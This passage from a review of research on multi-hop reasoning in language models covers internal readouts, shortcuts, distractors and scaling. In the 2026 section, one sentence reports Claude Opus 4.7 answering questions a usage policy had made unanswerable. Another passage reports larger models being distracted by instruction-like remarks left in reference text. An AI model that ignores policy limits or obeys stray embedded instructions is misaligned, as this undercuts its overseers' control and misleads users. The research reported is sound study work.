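All of these examples use well-known places, and the results are less clear-cut with other questions. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested Llama 3 3B on a range of two-step tasks. The prompt contained ten solved examples and a new item, with no explanation of the steps. One task was to find the opposite of an English word and translate it into Spanish, so that "bogus" leads to "authentic" and then "auténtico". Another was to give the birth year of a film's director, so that *Cape Fear* leads to Martin Scorsese and then 1942.

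Khandelwal and Pavlick looked at items where the model got both steps and the combined answer right. The logit lens showed the English opposite before the translation in nearly every case on the Spanish task, but almost never showed the director on the film task. Across all the tasks they analysed, 82% of the items had either a strong trace of the intermediate result or practically none.

They then tested whether the trace had any effect. They asked the model for the opposite of a different word in German, and took the internal state from the point where the English opposite was most visible. They copied that state into the Spanish run. Support for the original Spanish answer dropped sharply, and support for the Spanish translation of the other word's opposite rose by about a fifth as much. Because the copied state came from a German run, the Spanish run must have taken the English opposite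 from it and translated that. The effects were smaller on some other tasks, and smaller still where the lens had shown no intermediate result.

How often the middle step was visible on a task was only weakly related to the model's accuracy on that task (r² = 0.22, where 1 would be a perfect relationship and 0 none). On several tasks, the middle step also appeared when the model got the combined answer wrong.

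The way the model represents words was a better predictor of whether the intermediate result appeared. Each input word and each possible answer is represented by a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. For some tasks, a single fixed shift moves most inputs close to their answers. Khandelwal and Pavlick estimated the shift for each task from 100 examples and tested it on the rest. The better the shift worked, the less often the intermediate result appeared (r² = 0.65). The model seems to handle a task where the shift works well as one relation, much as people may know who their grandmother is without first thinking of a parent.

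It is unclear what that relation consists of in the film task. The answers had to match the director's exact birth year, which a film's age indicates only roughly. The model may have stored the link between film and birth year, which is plausible because an article about a director normally gives both. It may also represent the director in a form that the lens doesn't detect. Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with another readout and found a similar pattern, although the relationship with the fixed shift was weaker (r² = 0.30).

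### Whether the hops come in order

If a model takes one hop after another, the bridge entity should appear in earlier layers than the answer. *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of research on multi-step reasoning by Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026), describes 2024 experiments that support this. Biran and colleagues found the bridge entity in early layers and traced many wrong answers to the model identifying it too late. They then copied the state of a later layer back into an earlier one, which gave the network more layers to finish. According to Brauer and colleagues, this corrected up to 66% of the wrong answers. Those failures look like performance errors, since the model had the facts and a way to combine them but ran out of layers.

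Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Layer-Order Inversion* that this order does not hold for longer questions. They studied two- to four-hop questions that GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B had answered correctly. To read a layer, they used Patchscopes, a method that copies an internal state into a separate prompt asking the model to describe something. The researchers then see what the model describes. They recorded the earliest layer at which they could read each entity, at the *subject* (the name the question starts from) and at the question's last token.

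| Average earliest layer | First bridge entity, at the subject | Final answer, at the last token |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 4.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 5.6 | 4.2 |
| GPT-J-6B, two hops | 4.4 | 8.4 |
| GPT-J-6B, three hops | 3.6 | 5.1 |
| GPT-J-6B, four hops | 5.4 | 9.5 |

On three-hop questions, the final answer appeared before the second bridge entity in both Llama 3 and GPT-J, though not before the first. On four-hop questions, Llama 3's answer appeared before even the first bridge entity. GPT-J didn't show the full reversal there, but it had answered only 42 four-hop questions correctly.

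Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, including likely answers, and that later layers select among them. They compare the early answer to an intuition, but it could also be little more than a guess from the wording. A question that asks for a continent has few possible answers, so some guesses will be right before the model has used any of the facts.

Their interventions suggest that the early answer matters less than the order of the layers would imply. They disrupted the network's activity at different places and measured how far the probability of the right answer fell. In GPT-J, disrupting the early layers at the end of the question did more damage than disrupting them at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3, disrupting the end of the question did much less damage than disrupting the subject. So the early answer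 had little influence in Llama 3, the model where it came earliest. The readouts show that the layers don't simply work through one hop after another, but they don't show that Llama 3 got its answers without the bridge entities.

### Reading the dots

Brauer and colleagues also examined what DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2 compute while they process filler placed after a question, such as a row of dots. In one task, the models had to recall two numbers, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten (74) and carbon (6), and add them. When DeepSeek answered correctly, the logit lens showed the first number at the early dots, the second number at later dots, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When it answered wrongly, both numbers were usually visible but the sum was missing.

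Nobody could tell from the wrong answer alone whether the model had forgotten an atomic number or failed to add. By Millière and Rathkopf's criterion, a failure in the joining step itself can count against competence. But the filler turned about 9% of DeepSeek's answers from wrong to right, so at least some of its failures to add came from too little computation.

The two numbers in that task don't depend on each other, so it has no bridge entity, but the questions about the last letter of a capital's name do have one. On these and similar questions about chemical elements, the name of the city or element was among the two strongest words in the readout in 67% of DeepSeek's correct answers and 62% of Kimi's. When another language model interpreted a longer list of words from the readout, it identified the name in over 90% of cases. That figure partly reflects the interpreter's ability to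 infer the name from other words. On the addition task, its success rate with DeepSeek fell from 82% to 36% when the researchers removed every word that wasn't a number.

To test whether the model used what it had computed at the dots, the researchers transplanted the stored states at those positions from one question to another. For example, the two questions might add the same number to different people's ages at death. With 100 dots, the model then gave the answer to the question the states came from 13% of the time. This rate is modest, probably because the model could still read the original question. The effect depended on which positions were transplanted. In the task with two atomic numbers, transplanting only the 12 positions where the first number was often readable had 93% of the effect of transplanting all of them, while transplanting the other 41 had little effect.

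They also transplanted dots between short systems of equations in which each value depends on the one before. This changed the answer 35% of the time, but only 6% of the answers became the other question's answer. Most changes came from disrupting the calculation, so this result is weaker evidence of a reusable intermediate step than Haiku's change from Austin to Sacramento.

### A shortcut or another way of reasoning

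A model might reliably give directors' birth years without ever representing the director. One view is that this is a shortcut, because a stored link between *Cape Fear* and 1942 works only for that film and skips both facts the question was meant to test. Pan and colleagues use the term this way. They cite work by Ju and colleagues on *knowledge editing*, in which researchers alter a fact stored in a model and check whether related answers change too. Many failures came from neurons that linked the first entity directly to the final answer. If researchers edited the model to treat someone else as the director of *Cape Fear*, such a link would still produce 1942.

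The opposite view is that researchers shouldn't require a network to take the same intermediate steps as a person, because that would be mechanistic chauvinism. A fixed shift that maps thousands of words to their answers is more general than a list of memorised pairs. Khandelwal and Pavlick suggest that a model's basic units may be the relations it represents well, and that it works step by step only when it lacks a suitable unit. For example, "director's birth year" could be as basic to the model as "director". They expect the step-by-step mechanism to generalise better, but did not test this.

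Changing one of the facts can show which view is right. If a prompt introduces a new film by Scorsese and the model gives 1942 as the director's birth year, or gives another year when the director is changed, it uses both facts, even if no readout shows the director. If its answers don't follow such changes, it is recalling stored results instead of combining facts. A fixed shift between the positions of familiar words doesn't settle the question, because the model learned those positions from the same text that contained the answers.

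A direct route also doesn't show that a model can't join facts. Haiku, for example, had both a shortcut to Austin and a working route through Texas. There is some evidence that models need explicit intermediate results for harder problems. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic researchers identified the internal representations that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could readily put into words. When they suppressed these, the model still wrote fluently and made many simple inferences but struggled with more complex internal reasoning. If the same division holds for multi-hop questions, models would answer familiar combinations of facts directly and need the bridge entity for unfamiliar ones.

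### Models and questions still to examine

Outsiders can't inspect the layers of a closed model, so most of this research uses open-weight models, often with 8 billion parameters or fewer. Anthropic's studies are exceptions because the company can inspect its own models. Brauer and colleagues studied the far larger DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, but they chose tasks whose intermediate results are single numbers or names. Most of the other experiments use one-sentence questions with a bridge entity that a readout can easily name.

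Few studies have looked inside models as they read text containing plausible but wrong chains of facts, where inspection could be most useful. Pan and colleagues cite one, by Guo and colleagues (2025), which found that pretrained models guessed among the plausible answers when the text contained distractors. After fine-tuning, the models instead retrieved the intermediate entities in turn. This supports the suspicion that a model can answer ordinary questions without joining facts. But it also shows that training can change the mechanism, so the result may not apply to current models.

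The same methods could help explain mistakes like GPT-4's on the remake of *Spy Hunter*, where it named the invented Jonathan Fields instead of Adam Dawes. In an open model that made the same mistake, researchers could look for *Road Blaster*, the invented game, in the layers before the answer and replace it with *Spy Hunter*. If the answer then changed to Adam Dawes, the model was joining facts and had gone wrong at the first hop. If it stayed the same, word matching would be the more likely explanation, provided the replacement had worked.

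## Larger models: fewer shortcuts or subtler ones

Altered copies of gold paragraphs that had misled fine-tuned models did not mislead prompted models, but complete but wrong reasoning paths lowered the prompted models' scores. Bhuiya and colleagues concluded that the newer models still avoid multi-hop reasoning, though "in more subtle ways" than their predecessors. On this account, a larger model detects more patterns in text, including misleading ones, so increasing a model's size replaces crude shortcuts with subtle ones.

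A more optimistic account is that scale removes shortcuts, because a model that joins facts reliably has less need for cues. A sceptic could say that only the tests have changed. Researchers drop a test once models pass it, then build one that the new models fail. Published failures would look subtler over time even if models had always had the same weaknesses, because few people give the new tests to old models.

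These accounts make different predictions about what happens when models of different sizes take the same tests.

| Account | Crude cue, such as a matching word | Subtle cue, such as a wrong path |
|---|---|---|
| Scale removes shortcuts | Larger models follow it less | Larger models follow it less |
| Scale makes shortcuts subtler | Larger models follow it less | Larger models follow it as much or more |
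| Only the tests have changed | Larger models follow it less | Smaller and older models already followed it |

The sceptic's account is compatible with steady progress. It only denies that the subtle shortcuts are new.

### Wrong paths and model size

With four false paragraphs, which normally make up two wrong paths, GPT-3.5 lost 35 F1 points and GPT-4 lost 14. GPT-4 answered a different and smaller set of questions, all with linked paragraphs and a changed name. These two features can't explain much of the difference, because neither had much effect on GPT-3.5's loss. But OpenAI has not published the size of either model, and GPT-4 may differ from GPT-3.5 in training as much as in scale.

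The two Llama-2 models allow a cleaner comparison because they come from one family. Over all the questions, the 13-billion-parameter model lost 26% of its F1 score and the 70-billion-parameter model lost 21%. The larger model lost more points, 14.5 against 12.0, but the percentage is the better measure here because the smaller model started at only 45.8 and had fewer right answers to lose.

On the questions that Bhuiya and colleagues used to compare prompts, the larger model did better by either measure. It lost about 30% of its score, while the smaller one lost 49%. With more explicit instructions in the prompt, the larger model lost 40% and the smaller one 45%. So having five times as many parameters reduced the loss, but how much depended on the prompt.

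Links between false paragraphs made less difference to the larger of two Llama-2 models, the opposite of what one would expect if larger models followed subtler cues. The 13B model's score fell by 32% when the false paragraphs were linked and by 16% when they were not. The 70B model's score fell by 24% and 18%, respectively. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and the linked and unlinked sets contained different questions.

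Longformer's result supports the sceptic. This much smaller model, fine-tuned on HotpotQA, belongs to a generation that earlier tests had shown to rely on word matching. The false paragraphs lowered its score by 24%, about as much as they lowered the Llama-2 models' scores, so this weakness predates the larger models. Longformer did have more trouble than the prompted models with imitations of the second hop. But Llama-2-13B already ignored these imitations, and increasing the size to 70B made no difference. The improvement may have come from prompting models instead of fine-tuning them, or from their general training.

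Larger models also lost less on CRiT-QA, the test by Yun and colleagues that combines invented facts with wrong paths. Claude Haiku 4.5's EM score was 38% lower than on MuSiQue, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5's was 27% lower. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash lost 31% and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 25%. This pattern doesn't hold across companies, because GPT-3.5 lost only 22%, less than either Claude model. Its MuSiQue score was already low, and perhaps the questions it could answer were the easy ones.

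### Combining facts that a model knows

In 2022, Press and colleagues measured the compositionality gap in the GPT-3 family. The gap is how often a model that knows two facts still gets a question combining them wrong. Larger models knew more individual facts, but the gap did not shrink. Venuto and Venuto still cite this as evidence that scale alone does not solve the problem.

Khandelwal and Pavlick found in 2025 that the gap did shrink with size, up to a point, in two newer model families. They also compared models that reason in writing with ordinary models of the same generation.

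| Comparison | Gap in the first model | Gap in the second |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B and 405B | 72% | 39% |
| OLMo 2, 1B and 32B | 74% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reasons in writing | 41% | 31% |
| GPT-4o and o4-mini, which reasons in writing | 49% | 18% |

In both families, each increase in size helped less than the one before, and Llama 3 gained nothing between 70B and 405B. The comparison used only 400 questions, so it could have missed a small gain. If a model got both steps right on 300 of them, chance could move a gap of 39% by five or six points in either direction. The gap also varies by task, from 20% to 100% for Llama 3 3B over a longer list.

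Written reasoning made more difference than the last several-fold increase in size. OpenAI sells o4-mini as a small model, yet its gap was less than half of GPT-4o's. The reason is unclear, as Khandelwal and Pavlick acknowledge, because OpenAI discloses little about either model and the two may also differ in their use of external tools. Still, DeepSeek's models show a smaller difference in the same direction, and a model that can write down the first result has an easier task than one that must hold it internally.

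A smaller gap doesn't necessarily mean that a model is better at combining facts. *Composition Collapse* (2026) points out that one correct answer about a fact doesn't show that the model can reproduce it inside a longer question. Suppose a model recalls each fact 80% of the time, depending on the wording. On questions where it passed both single-fact checks, it would recall both facts again 0.8² = 64% of the time. It would show a gap of 36% even if it always combined the facts it recalled correctly. With 95% recall, the gap would be about 10%. Some of the improvement from 1B to 405B may therefore come from more reliable recall of single facts.

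Making small models larger can do little for multi-hop reasoning or even harm it. Allen-Zhu, whose largest models had only begun to combine two facts, expects three hops to require even larger training runs. A larger network can store more answers instead of working them out, and Karmim and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that scaling can make composition from memory worse because it favours memorised shortcuts.

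The gap was still large in models from 2026. *Omanic* (Gu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) contains 967 closed-book questions, each with four hops, at least one of which requires arithmetic. One question is which party in the home country of *Candida*'s author was founded as many years before 1968 as there are ways to choose a committee of three from seven candidates. The author is Bernard Shaw, the country is Ireland and there are 35 possible committees, so the answer is Fine Gael, founded in 1933. Ten trained reviewers checked the questions, and the models chose from four options.

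| Right answers | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 45% | 73% |

When a model could answer all four steps of a question separately, it chose the right final answer only about 60% of the time without written steps and about 82% with them, averaged over the models. Some of these correct answers were lucky guesses. If models guess at random among the four options when they fail to join the facts, they joined them on about 47% of the questions without written steps and 76% with them.

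Training on similar questions helped a small model as much as a large increase in size might have. The open model Qwen3-8B scored 26%, no better than chance. After Gu and colleagues trained it on about 10,000 questions from the same generator, it scored 54%, higher than GPT-5.4 did without written steps. The researchers think it learned to carry information from one hop to the next. It could also have learned how the generator tends to write wrong options, but that would not explain why its scores also rose on six other reasoning and mathematics tests.

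### A fall from 87 to 37

*Lost in the Noise* (Lee and colleagues, January 2026) reports scores for seven reasoning models on MuSiQue, first without distractors, then with irrelevant documents, and then with hard distractors that resemble the question.

| MuSiQue score | No distractors | Random documents | Hard distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87.3 | 85.0 | 37.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80.0 | 69.0 | 67.2 |
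| gpt-oss-120b | 85.0 | 74.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 75.0 | 64.0 | 22.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 70.0 | 68.0 | 16.2 |

At first sight, this is evidence against the claim that scale removes shortcuts. Gemini had the best score without distractors but lost more than half of it when they were added, while DeepSeek-R1 did about as well with hard distractors as with random documents.

The distractors probably didn't make the answers unclear enough to explain a drop this large. Lee and colleagues had Gemini write the distractors for some other tasks, but for MuSiQue they used paragraphs already in the dataset and had a model check that these neither changed the answer nor gave it away. People had scored 78 F1 on MuSiQue with its usual distractors. Some questions are probably faulty, but far fewer than half.

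The scores themselves are more doubtful. On MultihopRAG, another multi-hop test in the study, five models ranging from an 8-billion-parameter model to Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 26 and 33 with hard distractors. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b scored 63 and 72, and they were the only two models that Lee and colleagues ran through an outside service, Together AI. Because the other five scored almost the same despite their very different strengths, a difference in set-up is at least as likely to explain the gap as a difference in reasoning. The paper also gives a second MuSiQue score for Qwen3-30B with hard distractors, 46.5, which is more than twice the first.

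Yun and colleagues report a score of just 59 EM for the same Gemini model on MuSiQue, even though they supplied only the gold paragraphs. Differences in scoring can explain much of the gap between 59 and 87, since Gemini's F1 score was 74. Lee and colleagues had a model judge whether an answer was right in substance. They also used pass@k, which estimates how often at least one of *k* attempts succeeds, and they appear to have set *k* to 8 for MuSiQue. A model that answers a question correctly three times in ten would succeed at least once in eight attempts 94% of the time (1 − 0.7⁸).

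*Omanic* shows how much scoring can matter for a single model. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out its steps, it picked the right option on 73% of the questions, but its exact-match (EM) score was 15% when it had to supply the answer itself. Writing an answer is harder than choosing one, but a good part of that difference must come from correct answers worded differently from the reference.

Such lenient scoring makes Gemini's 37.4 more striking, if the figure is right, because all eight of its attempts would have failed on most questions. An occasional lapse would not explain eight failures on the same question, so the cause must be more persistent, whether in the model or in the set-up.

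In a separate experiment, Lee and colleagues tested six Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found that distractors generally hurt the larger ones less. The biggest improvement came between 4B and 8B, and the 14B and 32B models did almost equally well. Llama 3's compositionality gap similarly narrowed with model size and then leveled off.

### When longer reasoning goes wrong

Lee and colleagues also collected five answers to each question, sorted them by the length of their reasoning and compared the accuracy of the groups. On MuSiQue without distractors, answers with longer reasoning were more accurate. With hard distractors, they were less accurate on every test, including MuSiQue.

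Hard questions can't explain this, because each question contributed both long and short answers. But the length may not have caused the errors, since a confused model is likely to write more as it tries to recover. In one published example, the model had to name the highest city in the state where Dell ranks sixth by revenue. It soon identified the state as Texas. It then brought in facts about Tennessee and Lake Superior, considered Fort Davis, which is the right answer, and finally chose Austin because Dell has its headquarters there. The model had completed the first hop correctly and had considered the right answer, so this looks more like interference than a shortcut around the reasoning.

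Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, changed the length of answers directly. Hakim first tested 31 models on 1,485 problems from five standard benchmarks. On 115 of the problems, models with up to 10 billion parameters did better on average than those with 70 billion or more. Hakim then retested three small and four large models on these 115 problems with a word limit, such as 50 words for mathematics. The large models' accuracy rose from 40% to about 67%, and the small models' accuracy fell by three percentage points.

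The weights stayed the same, so the large models could already solve many of these problems, and the usual prompt obscured that ability. But the 26-point gain probably overstates the effect of brevity. Hakim chose the problems because large models had done badly on them, and some of those failures must have been accidents of wording that any new prompt might undo. The problems also make up only 7.7% of the total, so a 26-point gain on them would raise the overall score by two points, even if the word limit did no harm elsewhere.

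The result also doesn't carry over easily to multi-hop questions. The closest of the five benchmarks is BoolQ, which asks yes/no questions about a passage. There the word limit left the small models' lead almost unchanged, at 24.3 points instead of 23.5. Hakim argues that BoolQ requires a reader to combine several sentences, so some of the extra writing helps. This would fit the results from *Omanic* and o4-mini. Models need to write down intermediate results, but what they write after that can cause errors.

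### Cues that larger models follow more

Some experiments have found that larger models follow certain cues more than smaller ones do. In *Large Language Models Can be Lazy Learners*, Tang, Kong and colleagues (2023) planted a cue in a prompt's worked examples. In one task, the model saw four examples and then had to label film reviews as positive or negative. Every example with one of the labels ended in the same irrelevant word, such as "movie". The researchers then added that word to new reviews whose correct label was the other one, so a model that had picked up the cue would get them wrong.

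They reported that larger models lost more accuracy, but the trend is uneven. Averaged over four datasets, the planted word lowered accuracy by 9, 5, 9 and 19 points for the OPT models with 1.3, 2.7, 6.7 and 13 billion parameters. A planted sentence, "This is a shortcut", lowered it by 30, 31, 30 and 33 points. So the trend for OPT rests mainly on the largest model's drop with the planted word. The smaller of the two GPT-2 models they tested lost very little on most of these tests, but it had scored about 50% on the original reviews, no better than chance, so it had hardly any accuracy to lose.

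The planted word also predicted the label perfectly within the prompt. A model that learns more from its examples will learn such a rule more readily, much as larger models learned to judge bets by their outcomes. This is a real weakness, but a repeated word is a very crude cue, and all three accounts predict that larger models will follow it less.

Two studies tested how irrelevant text before a question affects a model's answer. In *Better and Worse with Scale* (2026), a word such as "warm" became a more likely answer simply because it had just appeared. This effect grew with model size, while another effect of the context shrank. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) measured the effect of whole sentences. The tendency to repeat a sentence from the prompt fell from 3.91 in the smallest Qwen3 model to 3.35 in the largest, on the paper's scale, while a statement's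 influence on a different response with a related meaning rose from 0.06 to 0.27. The paper concludes that larger models react less to the words themselves and more to their meaning.

That is the best direct evidence that cues get subtler with scale, because the same models were given both tests and the effects moved in opposite directions. But it only shows how single statements influence the models, which did not have to join any facts. The two papers also disagree about crude repetition, perhaps because one measured words and the other sentences.

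Larger models may also be too ready to follow instructions. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) gave models tasks on a reference text containing leftover remarks that looked like instructions, such as an editor's comment. Larger models were more likely to be distracted by these remarks. The paper notes that some earlier trends of this kind reversed when researchers tested still larger models, so the OPT result may not hold beyond 13 billion parameters.

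Model size made little difference to how consistently models followed cues from their training data. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) examined the Tülu 3 models, which have 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and were trained on the same example conversations. All three had picked up chance patterns, such as giving shorter replies in Malay and Indonesian. The smallest model followed these patterns most consistently, but there was no clear trend with size.

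Scale does seem to help when a model has to check a detail. *Fragile Thoughts* (2026) planted faults in chains of thought and measured how robust models were to them. A tenfold increase in size raised the robustness score for arithmetic errors by 0.19. For comparison, even the small models scored about 0.9 for skipped steps. Superfluous steps barely affected models of any size. A wrong path also fails on a detail, which may be why larger models usually lose a smaller share of their score to it.

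### The models of 2026

Models still make more errors on long chains when each step depends on an outside tool. In *VAKRA* (2026), a model has to call a series of programs and use each result to decide which one to call next and with what settings. Every model except GPT-5.5 lost more than half of its accuracy as the chains got longer. If three extra steps halve a model's accuracy, it gets each of those steps right about 79% of the time. Claude Opus 4.7 did worst on questions that a usage policy had made unanswerable, scoring 2.4%, apparently because it tried to answer them anyway.

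Newer models have improved quickly on simpler chains. GPT-6 Astra, for example, got a perfect score on lookups of up to ten hops. AI systems also proved open mathematical problems in 2026, which shows that models can sustain long chains of valid steps. But a mathematical proof leaves little room for shortcuts, unlike many ordinary multi-hop questions.

Tao and colleagues' results suggest that current models take different shortcuts from older ones. Wrong paths barely hurt the performance of the three 2026 models they tested, so by this measure the weakness that Bhuiya and colleagues found has largely disappeared. But on ordinary MuSiQue questions, the same models could usually answer without one of the needed facts.

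Much of that comes from memory, and larger models can be expected to have more shortcuts of this kind. A model that has stored more facts can supply more of the missing ones, and it is also more likely to have stored the answer. This kind of shortcut is hard to detect from a score because it produces right answers and distractors don't make it fail. Blocking it is easier, and Tao and colleagues largely did so by using invented facts and wrong paths.
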